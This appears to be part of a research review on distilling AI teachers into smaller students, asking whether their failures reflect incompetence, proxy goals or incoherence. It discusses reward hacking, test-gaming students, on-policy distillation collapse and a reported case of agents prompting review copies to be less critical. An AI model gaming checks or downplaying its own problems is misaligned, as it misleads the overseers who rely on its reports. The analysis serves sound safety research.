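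Whether the student has a goal or a habit makes no difference to the damage on familiar jobs. A student that omits whatever the tests leave out will overcharge the shop's customers either way, and Shah and colleagues' definition requires only the behaviour. The distinction could matter when the student gets more time or new tools, because a habit stays as it is, while a model that searches for ways to reach its proxy could find new ones. Hubinger and colleagues think that limited capacity makes approximate alignment more likely, but also makes a model less likely to be an optimizer. As students get smaller, the case that they follow a proxy gets stronger, but the case that they would look for new ways to serve it gets weaker. So the warning about suboptimality alignment applies more to a moderately reduced copy of a very capable model than to a tiny one.

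### What a distorted goal would look like

A student with a distorted goal should score well on the proxy in the same jobs where it fails at the intended goal. In the 30 deployment jobs where the proxy and the intended goal differ, it should pass the visible tests about as often as usual.

Extra attempts help an honest student that sometimes gets refunds right, but they shouldn't much help one that stops when the visible tests pass, because it will leave refunds out every time. A student that never learned about refunds will also overcharge every time, so errors in one direction aren't enough to identify a student that works only to the visible tests. A stronger sign would be that it omits several requirements, such as refunds, repeated orders and foreign currencies, that have nothing in common except that no visible test covers them.

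The company could also move a refund test from the hidden set to the visible one. A student that was only trying to pass the visible tests should start to pass it, either by writing refund code or by adding a line to its table. An honest student that can't write refund code should mostly keep failing it.

Finally, the company could distil the same teacher into smaller and smaller students. If the students are pursuing a distorted goal, failures should rise fastest on jobs where the tests and the specification disagree, while the pass rate on visible tests stays high for longer. If they are only losing skill, performance on those jobs and on the visible tests should decline together.

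## The case that most failures follow no goal at all

In both views so far, a failing student pursues a goal, either the teacher's or a cruder substitute. A third view is that most AI failures follow no goal. A model given the same task twice will often fail in two different ways, and no single goal explains both failures.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a strong version of this view, the hot mess theory, which suggests that agents generally behave less coherently as they get smarter. He questioned an assumption in a familiar argument about dangerous AI, that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal with inhuman consistency. He pointed out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, change their goals and sabotage themselves. Language models seemed similar to him. He wrote that when one behaves unexpectedly, it is almost never because it is pursuing a clear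 goal instead of following its instructions. In his view, its behavior is badly thought out and would have been different if the prompt's wording or the random seed had changed slightly.

He tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances who did research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions. Without knowing his hypothesis, five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

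Sohl-Dickstein described this as a pilot and reported that the raters agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence. They may have differed because the question asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the follow-up research, noted that these are different things. Google has a more complex goal than a thermostat, but that doesn't mean Google undermines itself.

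An agent with low coherence can still be effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 40% scores 40.

### Bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in measurable terms. Statisticians divide a predictor's error into bias, which is how far its average answer lies from the right one, and variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around that average. An AI system's errors should be mostly bias if it reliably pursues the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it is a hot mess.

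Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as a member of the team. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

and defined a model's error-incoherence as variance divided by error. A score of 0 means that the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all of its error is scatter. In textbooks, the scatter usually comes from training a model several times. Here it comes from asking one trained model the same question repeatedly.

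If a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is right, we can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0) and the answer B as (0, 1, 0). If the error is the sum of the squared differences, any wrong answer has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. A model that always answers B therefore has a bias² of 2 and no variance. A model that guesses at random has an average answer of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its bias² is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)², or 0.67. Each of its guesses is as far from that average as the right answer is, so its variance is also 0.67.

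| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B or C at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row only ever makes one mistake, yet it has the highest score. The same thing happens with tests that a program passes or fails. If a student passes a test with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to an error of 1 − p. Its error-incoherence on that test is therefore p, the pass rate.

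Suppose the student programmer writes correct code on nine attempts out of ten, and on the tenth writes a table of the visible tests' answers. Its error-incoherence on the hidden refund test is 0.9, even though every failure comes from the same cheat. A high score shows that the student doesn't always fail, but its failures may still have a common cause.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 family at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They also ran models 30 times through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in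 which models repair real software and tests check the repairs. Most of their results use a version of the decomposition based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, but squared error gave the same pattern.

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. This held for every task and every frontier model they measured. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

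The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest, larger models still made fewer errors, but their variance shrank more slowly than their bias, so variance made up a larger share of the error. RobertM thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. He pointed out that in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

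Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, its variance fell to about 1/E of its original value and its bias stayed the same. If the random guesser in the table averaged four guesses, its variance would fall from 0.67 to 0.17 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, but its bias² would still be 0.67. Averaging wouldn't help the model that always answers B, because its answers don't vary. Voting among copies of a student doesn't reduce bias either, and it isn't much use when an action can't be undone, for example if the student has already deleted the shop's records.

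*The Hot Mess of AI* measures scatter in final results, but a model can also vary in how it reaches them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts how many different sequences of actions a model takes when it repeats a task. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where it used at most two sequences and 41–65% on tasks where it used four or more. But on the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models did better when they were inconsistent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model that does the same thing every time on a hard task is often repeating a mistake, and a small student model will find many of its teacher's tasks hard.

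### Copying an optimizer

One experiment by Hägele and colleagues closely resembles distillation. The teacher was a short hand-written program whose known goal was to find the lowest point of a valley-shaped function, and the students were neural networks of different sizes.

The height of the valley at a position x is f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), where x is a list of four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how steeply the ground rises in each direction. The team made the valley narrow, with the steepest direction curving 50 times as sharply as the shallowest. At each step, the teacher moved a fixed distance of 0.005 downhill. The team recorded 20,000 of the teacher's journeys, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the teacher's next step from its current position. The transformers ranged from about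 47,000 to about 5 million parameters.

The students trained only on positions that the teacher had reached. In the test, they continued from wherever their own steps took them, so one bad step could lead to unfamiliar positions. Each student took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the average end point lay from the bottom of the valley, and variance measured how widely the end points were scattered. The students always chose the most likely digit when writing out a step, so the scatter came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

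Larger students followed the teacher's path for longer. Both bias and variance in their error fell with size, but bias fell much faster. Their end points were on average close to the right place, with individual end points scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

All of the student models became more incoherent as their trajectories went on, but the rise levelled off sooner in the smaller ones. These stalled when they could no longer follow the teacher's trajectory. Once stalled, they stayed near the same point, so their variance fell and bias made up a larger share of their error.

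The larger students fit the case for harmless incompetence quite well, since they had roughly the right aim and too little skill. But the teacher had only one objective, and the experiment didn't include a simpler proxy that led to the same steps in training. It therefore can't show whether a student with too little capacity would have learned the objective or the proxy.

The smaller students are harder to interpret because, judging by the numbers alone, a student that keeps stopping short of the bottom could be aiming for somewhere else. RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, and that a model can consistently miss a target without preferring another one. The small students plainly had no such preference. He was arguing that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent AI, but his objection matters just as much for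 small students, because they often lack the ability. A student programmer with no room for the refund rule overcharges every time, so all of its error on the refund test is bias. A student that gets stuck repeating one phrase is just as consistent and isn't pursuing anything.

The hot mess theory is also weaker evidence than it first seems that small students fail without a goal. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents become less coherent as they get smarter, so a student less capable than its teacher should be more coherent. The Qwen3 results agree with this only weakly, and only on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the smaller models' errors were more scattered. A distilled student will probably make scattered errors on tasks it can handle and fail the same way each time on tasks it can't. Those repeated failures may not follow a goal either, but low variance can't show that.

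### Does scatter mean that there is no goal?

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, regardless of how much error there is. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it hardly ever makes a mistake. He asks why its high incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against people's interests. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

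A commenter who defended the paper replied that rocks are irrelevant because the paper is about very capable systems. The commenter argued that a capable system with the wrong objective will usually identify the action that best serves that objective and choose it every time. The CoinRun agent failed in this consistent way, as it kept running to the right and ignored the coin. Scattered failures in a capable system are therefore some evidence that it doesn't have a distorted goal. This seems right, though the evidence is weaker for a small student, which may have a wrong aim but not be capable enough to pursue it consistently.

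A system can also sometimes serve a goal best by varying its behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to choose at random among several moves, so a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors would look incoherent. RobertM adds that a model hiding its aims could behave well whenever researchers measured it and show only a few scattered errors.

The finding about longer reasoning may also reflect the difficulty of the questions, since models may simply think longer about harder ones. To address this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. One critic still objects that on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible,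 while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers from any model because of the questions themselves. A model may also reason for longer because it is already undecided. The correlation is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model less coherent.

Another response accepts the correlation but argues that "incoherence" lumps together three kinds of failure:

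- The model reads something important early on and loses track of it during a long task. Repeating the information just before the decision should prevent the mistake.
- The model never looks for the information, although a single question or search would have found it. Prompting it to ask should help.
- The model has the information, takes it into account and does the wrong thing anyway. This failure should survive both remedies.

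The response predicts that losing track accounts for most of the measured incoherence, especially in long tasks, and that the last kind is rare. It reports no experiments, but its tests would be easy to run on the student programmer. The company could repeat the sentence about refunds just before the student writes that part of the program. If the student then gets the refunds right, it probably had the right aim but had lost track of the instruction. On this account, many failures that look aimless are lapses by a system with the right aim, which brings the third view closer to the first.

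Failures that look unrelated can also have a common direction. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes working with AI systems on tasks that are hard to check. The work often seems to be going well until the user discovers that much less of it is sound than it appeared. When these systems start copies of themselves to review their work, they sometimes give the copies instructions that lead to less critical reviews. The post tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to downplay problems. Such a tendency could lead to a different mistake each time, all in the system's favour, and multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal it.

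The experiments also leave out the conditions most likely to produce a distorted goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it will dominate the error as models become more capable, because the other sources of error shrink. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured reward but fails the task the reward was meant to measure. So the strongest evidence for the third view comes from tasks without a flawed objective, and Hägele and colleagues expect flawed objectives to produce consistent failures.

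### The reply and the revision

A member of the team replied to RobertM's post, agreeing with part of it. The team member conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. "Coherence" could also mean how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related, and the team hadn't studied either. The team member also accepted that some of the writing, particularly in the blog post, had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

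The team then revised both the paper and the blog post. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence". The post had called the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to pursue, and it now calls them "a piece of evidence". It also describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the result about long tasks as the most robust. A paragraph on limitations has replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous. It explains that the method needs a well-defined right answer and therefore provides little evidence about open-ended or hidden goals.

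The revision didn't change everything RobertM had objected to. The post still introduces incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior", which is close to the ordinary meaning of the word but isn't what the experiments measured. The paper still concludes that advanced systems are likely to fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. That conclusion depends on inferring from scattered results that a goal is missing, and renaming the measure doesn't make that inference any stronger.

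### Where the three cases part

The same student could show harmless incompetence, a distorted goal and aimless failure on different jobs. Which is most common depends largely on the answers to three questions.

How a small student model fails when it can't match its teacher may depend on the distillation loss, the score that training tries to reduce. Some losses may push the student to spread its guesses over many answers, which would look like aimless failure. Others may push it to settle on a few answers it can manage, which could look like a distorted goal. If the loss favours whatever keeps the student closest to the teacher's purpose, the case for harmless incompetence is stronger.

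The cases also rest on different assumptions about how much skill it takes to exploit a proxy. If cheating on the visible tests takes more ability than honest programming, a student that can't write refund code can't cheat well either, but if it takes less, cheating may be the only thing a weak student does reliably.

The last question is which of the teacher's dispositions the student learns. If the teacher sometimes cheats or plays down its mistakes, a student might pick up those habits even if it loses much of the teacher's skill. Its distorted goal would then come from the teacher rather than from its own lack of capacity.

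## What the distillation objective rewards

The case for harmless incompetence started from the claim that training a student to copy never rewards it for pursuing a goal of its own, which holds for a student that can copy its teacher perfectly. A capacity-limited student has to make some mistakes, and training moves it toward the kinds that the loss penalizes least. Depending on the loss and the data, the result can look like noise, a fixed preference or an attempt to please the teacher.

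### Forward and reverse KL

Developers usually measure the gap between student and teacher with KL divergence. If p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the student does, there are two ways to calculate it:

forward KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

reverse KL = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each disagreement by how often the teacher gives the answer, and reverse KL by how often the student does. If the teacher gives an answer 10% of the time and the student gives it 0.1% of the time, that answer adds 0.46 to forward KL (using natural logarithms) and has almost no effect on reverse KL. If the two frequencies are swapped, the answer adds 0.46 to reverse KL instead.

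Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything its teacher does, even if the student also does some things the teacher wouldn't. Reverse KL pushes the student to avoid those things, even if it then leaves out some of what the teacher does.

Developers who train a student on a teacher's recorded answers are minimizing forward KL, even if they never calculate it. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard loss for this training equals forward KL plus a constant. Reverse KL suits methods in which the student writes the answers, because it averages over the student's outputs.

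In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two tendencies in a toy experiment with a student too simple to match its teacher. The teacher's probability distribution over ten outputs had several peaks, while the student's could have only one. When the student learned from samples of the teacher's outputs, it spread its probability over all ten. A single peak wide enough to cover all of the teacher's peaks also covers the gaps between them, so the student often chose outputs that the teacher rarely did. In the other version, the student produced its own outputs and a second network scored how much they resembled the teacher's. That student concentrated its probability on the peaks it could reach and left out the rest. The second method doesn't calculate reverse KL, but it has a similar effect.

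### One lost distinction

The same gap in a student's ability can look very different depending on the loss and the data. Suppose some of a shop's specifications list prices with tax included and others list them without it. The teacher can tell from the wording whether tax is included, but the student is too small to learn the distinction. The student's program can leave the price alone (A), add tax (B) or stop and ask the customer (C).

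When the price includes tax, the teacher picks A 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. When it doesn't, the teacher picks B 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The student can't distinguish the two situations, so it has to use the same probabilities for both.

Under forward KL, the best it can do is to average the teacher's two sets of probabilities, weighted by how common each situation is. Under reverse KL, the best compromise is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the teacher's probabilities in the two situations and the first makes up a share w of the jobs,

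q(x) ∝ p₁(x)ʷ · p₂(x)¹⁻ʷ

If the situations are equally common, this gives √(0.98 × 0.01), or 0.099, for both A and B, and 0.01 for C. Dividing by the total of 0.208 gives 47.6% each for A and B and 4.8% for C.

| Share of jobs with tax included | Loss | A: leave price | B: add tax | C: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Forward KL | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | Reverse KL | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
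| 90% | Forward KL | 88.3% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | Reverse KL | 96.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

With an even mix of jobs, the student seems to choose at random whether to add tax. If the company ran the same job ten times, it would get both answers about equally often and might conclude that the failures followed no goal. With the 90% mix and reverse KL, the student almost never adds tax, even on the jobs that need it. The shop then consistently undercharges its customers, and someone looking at the bills could easily decide that the student had learned to keep them low. The student has lost the same distinction in both cases. On the jobs that need tax, its error-incoherence, which on a pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate, drops from 0.48 to 0.025 only because the training data changed.

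Companies often set a model to give its most likely answer every time instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities. With the 90% mix, either student would then leave the tax off every bill. With the even mix, A and B are equally likely, so a small accident of training would decide between them, and the student would make the same choice every time.

The teacher chooses option C, asking the customer, 1% of the time in both situations. Forward KL preserves that rate, but under reverse KL the student asks almost five times as often when the jobs are evenly mixed, because A and B are each nearly forbidden in one of the situations, while C is merely unlikely in both. If the teacher asked 10% of the time in each situation and gave the wrong one of A and B 1% of the time, the reverse-KL student would ask in about 35% of cases, more often than it chose either A or B. Asking is sensible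 for a student that can't read the tax rule, but the arithmetic would be the same if C meant handing in an empty file.

The reassuring view needs the student's errors to be random, and nothing in the loss guarantees that.

### The teacher as a source of reward

The tax example treats the teacher's probabilities as a fixed target. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the answers and the teacher scores them. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the student writes, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given that token. Training makes the token more likely if the teacher's probability was higher than the student's, and less likely if it was lower.

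This gives the student feedback in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which the students in the valley experiment by Hägele and colleagues never got. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a standard component of recent open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that the method is also a form of reinforcement learning. They expand reverse KL into two parts:

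reverse KL = −(average of log p(x) over the student's choices + H(q))

H(q) is the student's entropy, which is higher when its output is more varied. Reducing reverse KL is the same as increasing the bracketed expression, so the student's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for whatever the student writes, plus a bonus for varied output.

In practice, each token's update depends on its advantage, log p − log q, where p is the probability the teacher gives the token and q is the probability the student gave it. If q is 25% and p is 50%, the advantage is +0.69. If p is instead 1%, the advantage is −3.2.

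On-policy distillation brings back Christiano's worry about rewards that don't track what people care about, because it scores the student's text by the probability the teacher assigns to it, which is a proxy for the text's quality. Since the student generates the text, the teacher often scores passages unlike any it would generate.

The student also learns little from the score about answers it never tries. Yu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher's most likely next token wasn't among the student's 16 most likely. At 95.5% of these, the student had less than a 1% chance of producing that token in four tries, so the teacher could rarely reward it. Similarly, when Cui and colleagues tested two successful pairs of models on competition mathematics, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The untrained student eventually solved 73 problems, with extra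 attempts on some, and the trained versions solved 65 and 63 of those. The trained versions were much more likely to succeed on a single try, however. This kind of distillation seems mostly to select among things the student can already do, and a bad score can select the wrong ones.

### Answers that never end

Cui and colleagues compared two teacher-student pairs, one in which on-policy distillation worked and one in which it failed. In the successful pair, both models had 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers had made the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, by further training the model that Cui and colleagues used as the student. In the failed pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table shows how the models did on three years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

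| Model | Correct | Hit length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

After training, the second student almost never finished an answer within its limit of about 8,000 tokens, though it still solved slightly more problems than before. Its loss settled as smoothly as in the successful pair, so the training curves showed no sign of the failure to finish.

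The teacher's answers hardly ever ran over the length limit and were never severely repetitive, so the student hadn't copied the habit from them. To find out where it came from, Cui and colleagues took answers the student had written before training and grouped them by average advantage. In the successful pair, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. In the failed pair, the highest groups contained more long, repetitive answers, and almost none of them were correct. The teacher's scoring in that pair therefore already gave bad answers higher scores before the first update, and training made those answers common.

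Training had followed these scores closely. Cui and colleagues compared the best-scoring and worst-scoring tenths of the untrained student's answers. By the end of training, the student's preference for the best-scoring answers over the worst-scoring ones had grown, on a logarithmic scale, by about 0.07 in the successful pair and about 26 in the failed one.

Yu and colleagues explain that a loop can score well because a sentence that has already appeared many times in a row is very likely to appear again, and a good language model will predict that it does. In their experiment with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the same base student, the share of repetitive answers rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it. One answer contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions of a phrase cut the measured divergence between student and teacher 63-fold, leaving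 their predictions almost identical even though the answer was worthless.

They also tested whether the teacher would break out of a loop. They cut off naturally occurring repetitive answers 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. It continued the loop in 93% of cases. A teacher that never starts a loop can therefore be unreliable at scoring one, so its own good writing is weak evidence that its scores are good.

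A student can also get a good score for a bad answer by padding it or stopping early. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, studied a version of on-policy distillation that averages the advantage over the whole answer. Suppose a student writes 200 tokens of faulty reasoning with an average advantage of −0.5. If it adds 1,800 tokens of filler that score zero, the average rises to −0.05, which removes most of the penalty for the faulty reasoning. Some of their students padded their answers like this. Others learned to write a safe opening, which scored well, and stop before any reasoning that might score badly. In both cases, the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

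### Teacher hacking without loops

Training on recorded answers avoids this feedback between student and teacher, but teacher hacking can still occur. Tiapkin and colleagues use this term for cases where a student gets closer to its teacher during training but further from the correct behaviour.

Normally nobody can measure the second distance, because the teacher is the best standard available. Tiapkin and colleagues got around this by treating a 3-billion-parameter model, which they called the oracle, as correct by definition. They trained a teacher on a limited number of the oracle's answers and then distilled the teacher into a student. In their main example, an 800-million-parameter teacher taught a 250-million-parameter student to summarize news articles, using the same recorded summaries 50 times. The student kept getting closer to the teacher. At first it also got closer to the oracle,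 but later it moved away from the oracle.

The student matched the teacher better and better on articles it had never seen, so it was learning something general about the teacher that wasn't true of the oracle, rather than memorizing its training examples as in ordinary overfitting. The effect was stronger when the data covered fewer articles with several summaries each. It didn't appear when training stopped after one to three passes, or when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh summaries throughout training.

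That last result seems to contradict the experiments with mathematics, in which answers written by the student caused the trouble. The length of the answers may explain part of the difference. A news summary is a few sentences long, but an answer to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a loop. The students also failed in different ways. Tiapkin's students picked up their teacher's inaccuracies, so a developer could have found them by studying the teacher. The looping students exploited the way their teachers scored text, and a developer who read only the teachers' own answers would have found nothing wrong.

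A student can also match more of the teacher's wording yet give worse answers. Chi and colleagues trained one student on recorded answers from GPT-5-Chat and another with a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The first student reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences, but another AI model rated its answers lower. The discriminator worked well only while it kept learning alongside the student. When they froze it and used it as the reward source, the student found a weakness after about 300 training steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were very unlike the teacher's. The teacher in on-policy distillation is also usually fixed.

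### Is this a distorted goal?

Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, which seems right because the student's worthless answers earned high scores. The collapse isn't goal misgeneralization, because the looping started on the training problems, where the feedback was wrong, rather than in new situations.

It is less clear that the student has a distorted goal. The evidence for one is that its failures share a direction, and someone who assumed only that it was trying to write text to which its teacher assigns high probability could have predicted them quite well. But the same prediction follows if the student has only acquired a habit of writing such text. The teacher's score affects the student only by changing its parameters during training. When the student answers a problem after training, it gets no score and doesn't need any information about the scores used in training.

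A student pursuing the teacher's approval should be able to try something else if repeating a sentence stopped working. In these experiments, the search for high-scoring behavior happened during training, over thousands of answers, and the finished student just repeated itself. Repetition takes hardly any skill, so the collapse looks more like a bad habit produced by a flawed score than a distorted goal. The student that writes a safe opening and stops is a slightly better candidate for a distorted goal, but it too could be following a fixed habit.

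The looping was consistent, since nearly all of the student's answers ran into the same limit. But the training score alone could have produced that consistency, even if the student had no aim.

A company can easily notice loops, and a billing program that never finishes won't send out wrong bills. A habit that earned the same score but produced plausible but wrong programs would be much more dangerous, and the experiments with loops can't show how often that happens.

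### Small student or mismatched teacher?

Small size probably wasn't why the students collapsed, since changing only their training helped. Cui and colleagues repeated the failed run with masking, which means they ignored every answer that reached the length limit when they updated the student. The student started to go wrong, then recovered. It averaged 13.2% accuracy on four sets of competition problems, compared with 10.2% without masking, although only about 10% of its answers still contributed to training.

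They also tried starting with a version of the same 1.7-billion-parameter student that had first learned from written examples. It never collapsed, and its accuracy reached 16.4%. The comparison with masking isn't entirely fair because this student was better to begin with, though it was no larger.

Yu and colleagues got a bigger improvement by changing the loss. Their method, TIDE, limits the penalty for tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability. It also trains the student directly on some tokens to which the teacher gives high probability but which the student rarely generates. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation left the base student's accuracy unchanged at 6.9%. TIDE raised it to 20.3% and cut the average answer from about 22,400 tokens to 7,300. The student clearly had the capacity to learn a good deal more than the ordinary loss had taught it.

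The failure also doesn't require a larger teacher. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one of the students that learned to stop early had a teacher of its own size, 1.7 billion parameters. When they limited extreme advantages, which stopped the manipulation of length, that teacher produced the best of the four students they compared. The strongest teacher, with 4 billion parameters, produced the worst, which solved only about 2% of one year's AIME problems. The strongest teacher tended to score that student's wrong answers higher than its right ones.

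Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the teacher's scores and the kind of text the student writes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), which first reported the failure that Cui and colleagues reproduced, similarly finds that a stronger teacher may not help if the two models reason differently. It also finds that an early mismatch can do lasting harm even if the models later come to agree. Researchers often measure the match by counting how many of the teacher's most likely next tokens are also among the student's. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) trained one small student with a range of teachers and found that the student's improvement followed the growth in this overlap more closely than it followed the teacher's accuracy.

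Overlap can also mislead, because two models stuck in the same loop overlap almost completely. When Yu and colleagues trained the base student only on the 60% of positions where it already agreed most with its teacher, its accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training on the 20% where the two disagreed most raised it to 14.6%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tried more directly to separate the effect of capacity from that of feedback quality. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it often got wrong, so the teacher mostly scored answers that had already gone wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight set-ups they counted, even as the student's divergence from its teacher kept shrinking. The main test had only 30 problems, and repeated runs of one set-up lowered accuracy by 0 to 20 points, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than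 its size. With a weaker student and easier problems, training with the same software raised accuracy by 4.6 points.

They argue that the student didn't lack capacity, because showing it a full worked solution raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on the problems it didn't always solve. That is only partly convincing, since following a solution is easier than finding one. On the 57 problems the student had never solved, it still failed more than 80% of the time even when shown the solution, so capacity may well have been the obstacle there.

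Mismatch is the better explanation of the collapses, but the comparisons leave much unresolved. The successful students were already much better at mathematics, and their teachers were closely related models. Cui, Yu and Wang all used students with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, so their results can't show whether a larger student with the same teacher would have avoided collapse. Size could matter indirectly, because a weaker student writes more bad answers for a flawed score to favour. The student in the tax example, by contrast, can't tell the two kinds of specification apart, so masking wouldn't help it, and a better-matched teacher or another loss could change only which mistake it makes.

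## How much ability it takes to exploit a proxy

The students that repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit needed hardly any skill to exploit their teachers' scores, but most proxies are harder to exploit. A weak student might therefore exploit a proxy less than a strong one because it lacks the ability. Or it might exploit the proxy more, because the intended task is even harder for it. Some experiments support each possibility.

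### Larger agents and faulty rewards

The usual evidence that exploitation takes ability comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 study in which larger models often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. It used four simulations: road traffic, government policy in the Covid pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for these simulations. Some gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers trained neural networks on each reward, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

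In one traffic simulation, a network controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for them, so average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the cars on the ramp never finished their journeys.

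True reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, when the networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. The other cases were less worrying. In one version of Riverraid, the reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was a high score in the game. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

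The study also varied ability through training time and precision of control. When a Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Letting the traffic network control acceleration more precisely left its proxy reward about the same but lowered its true reward.

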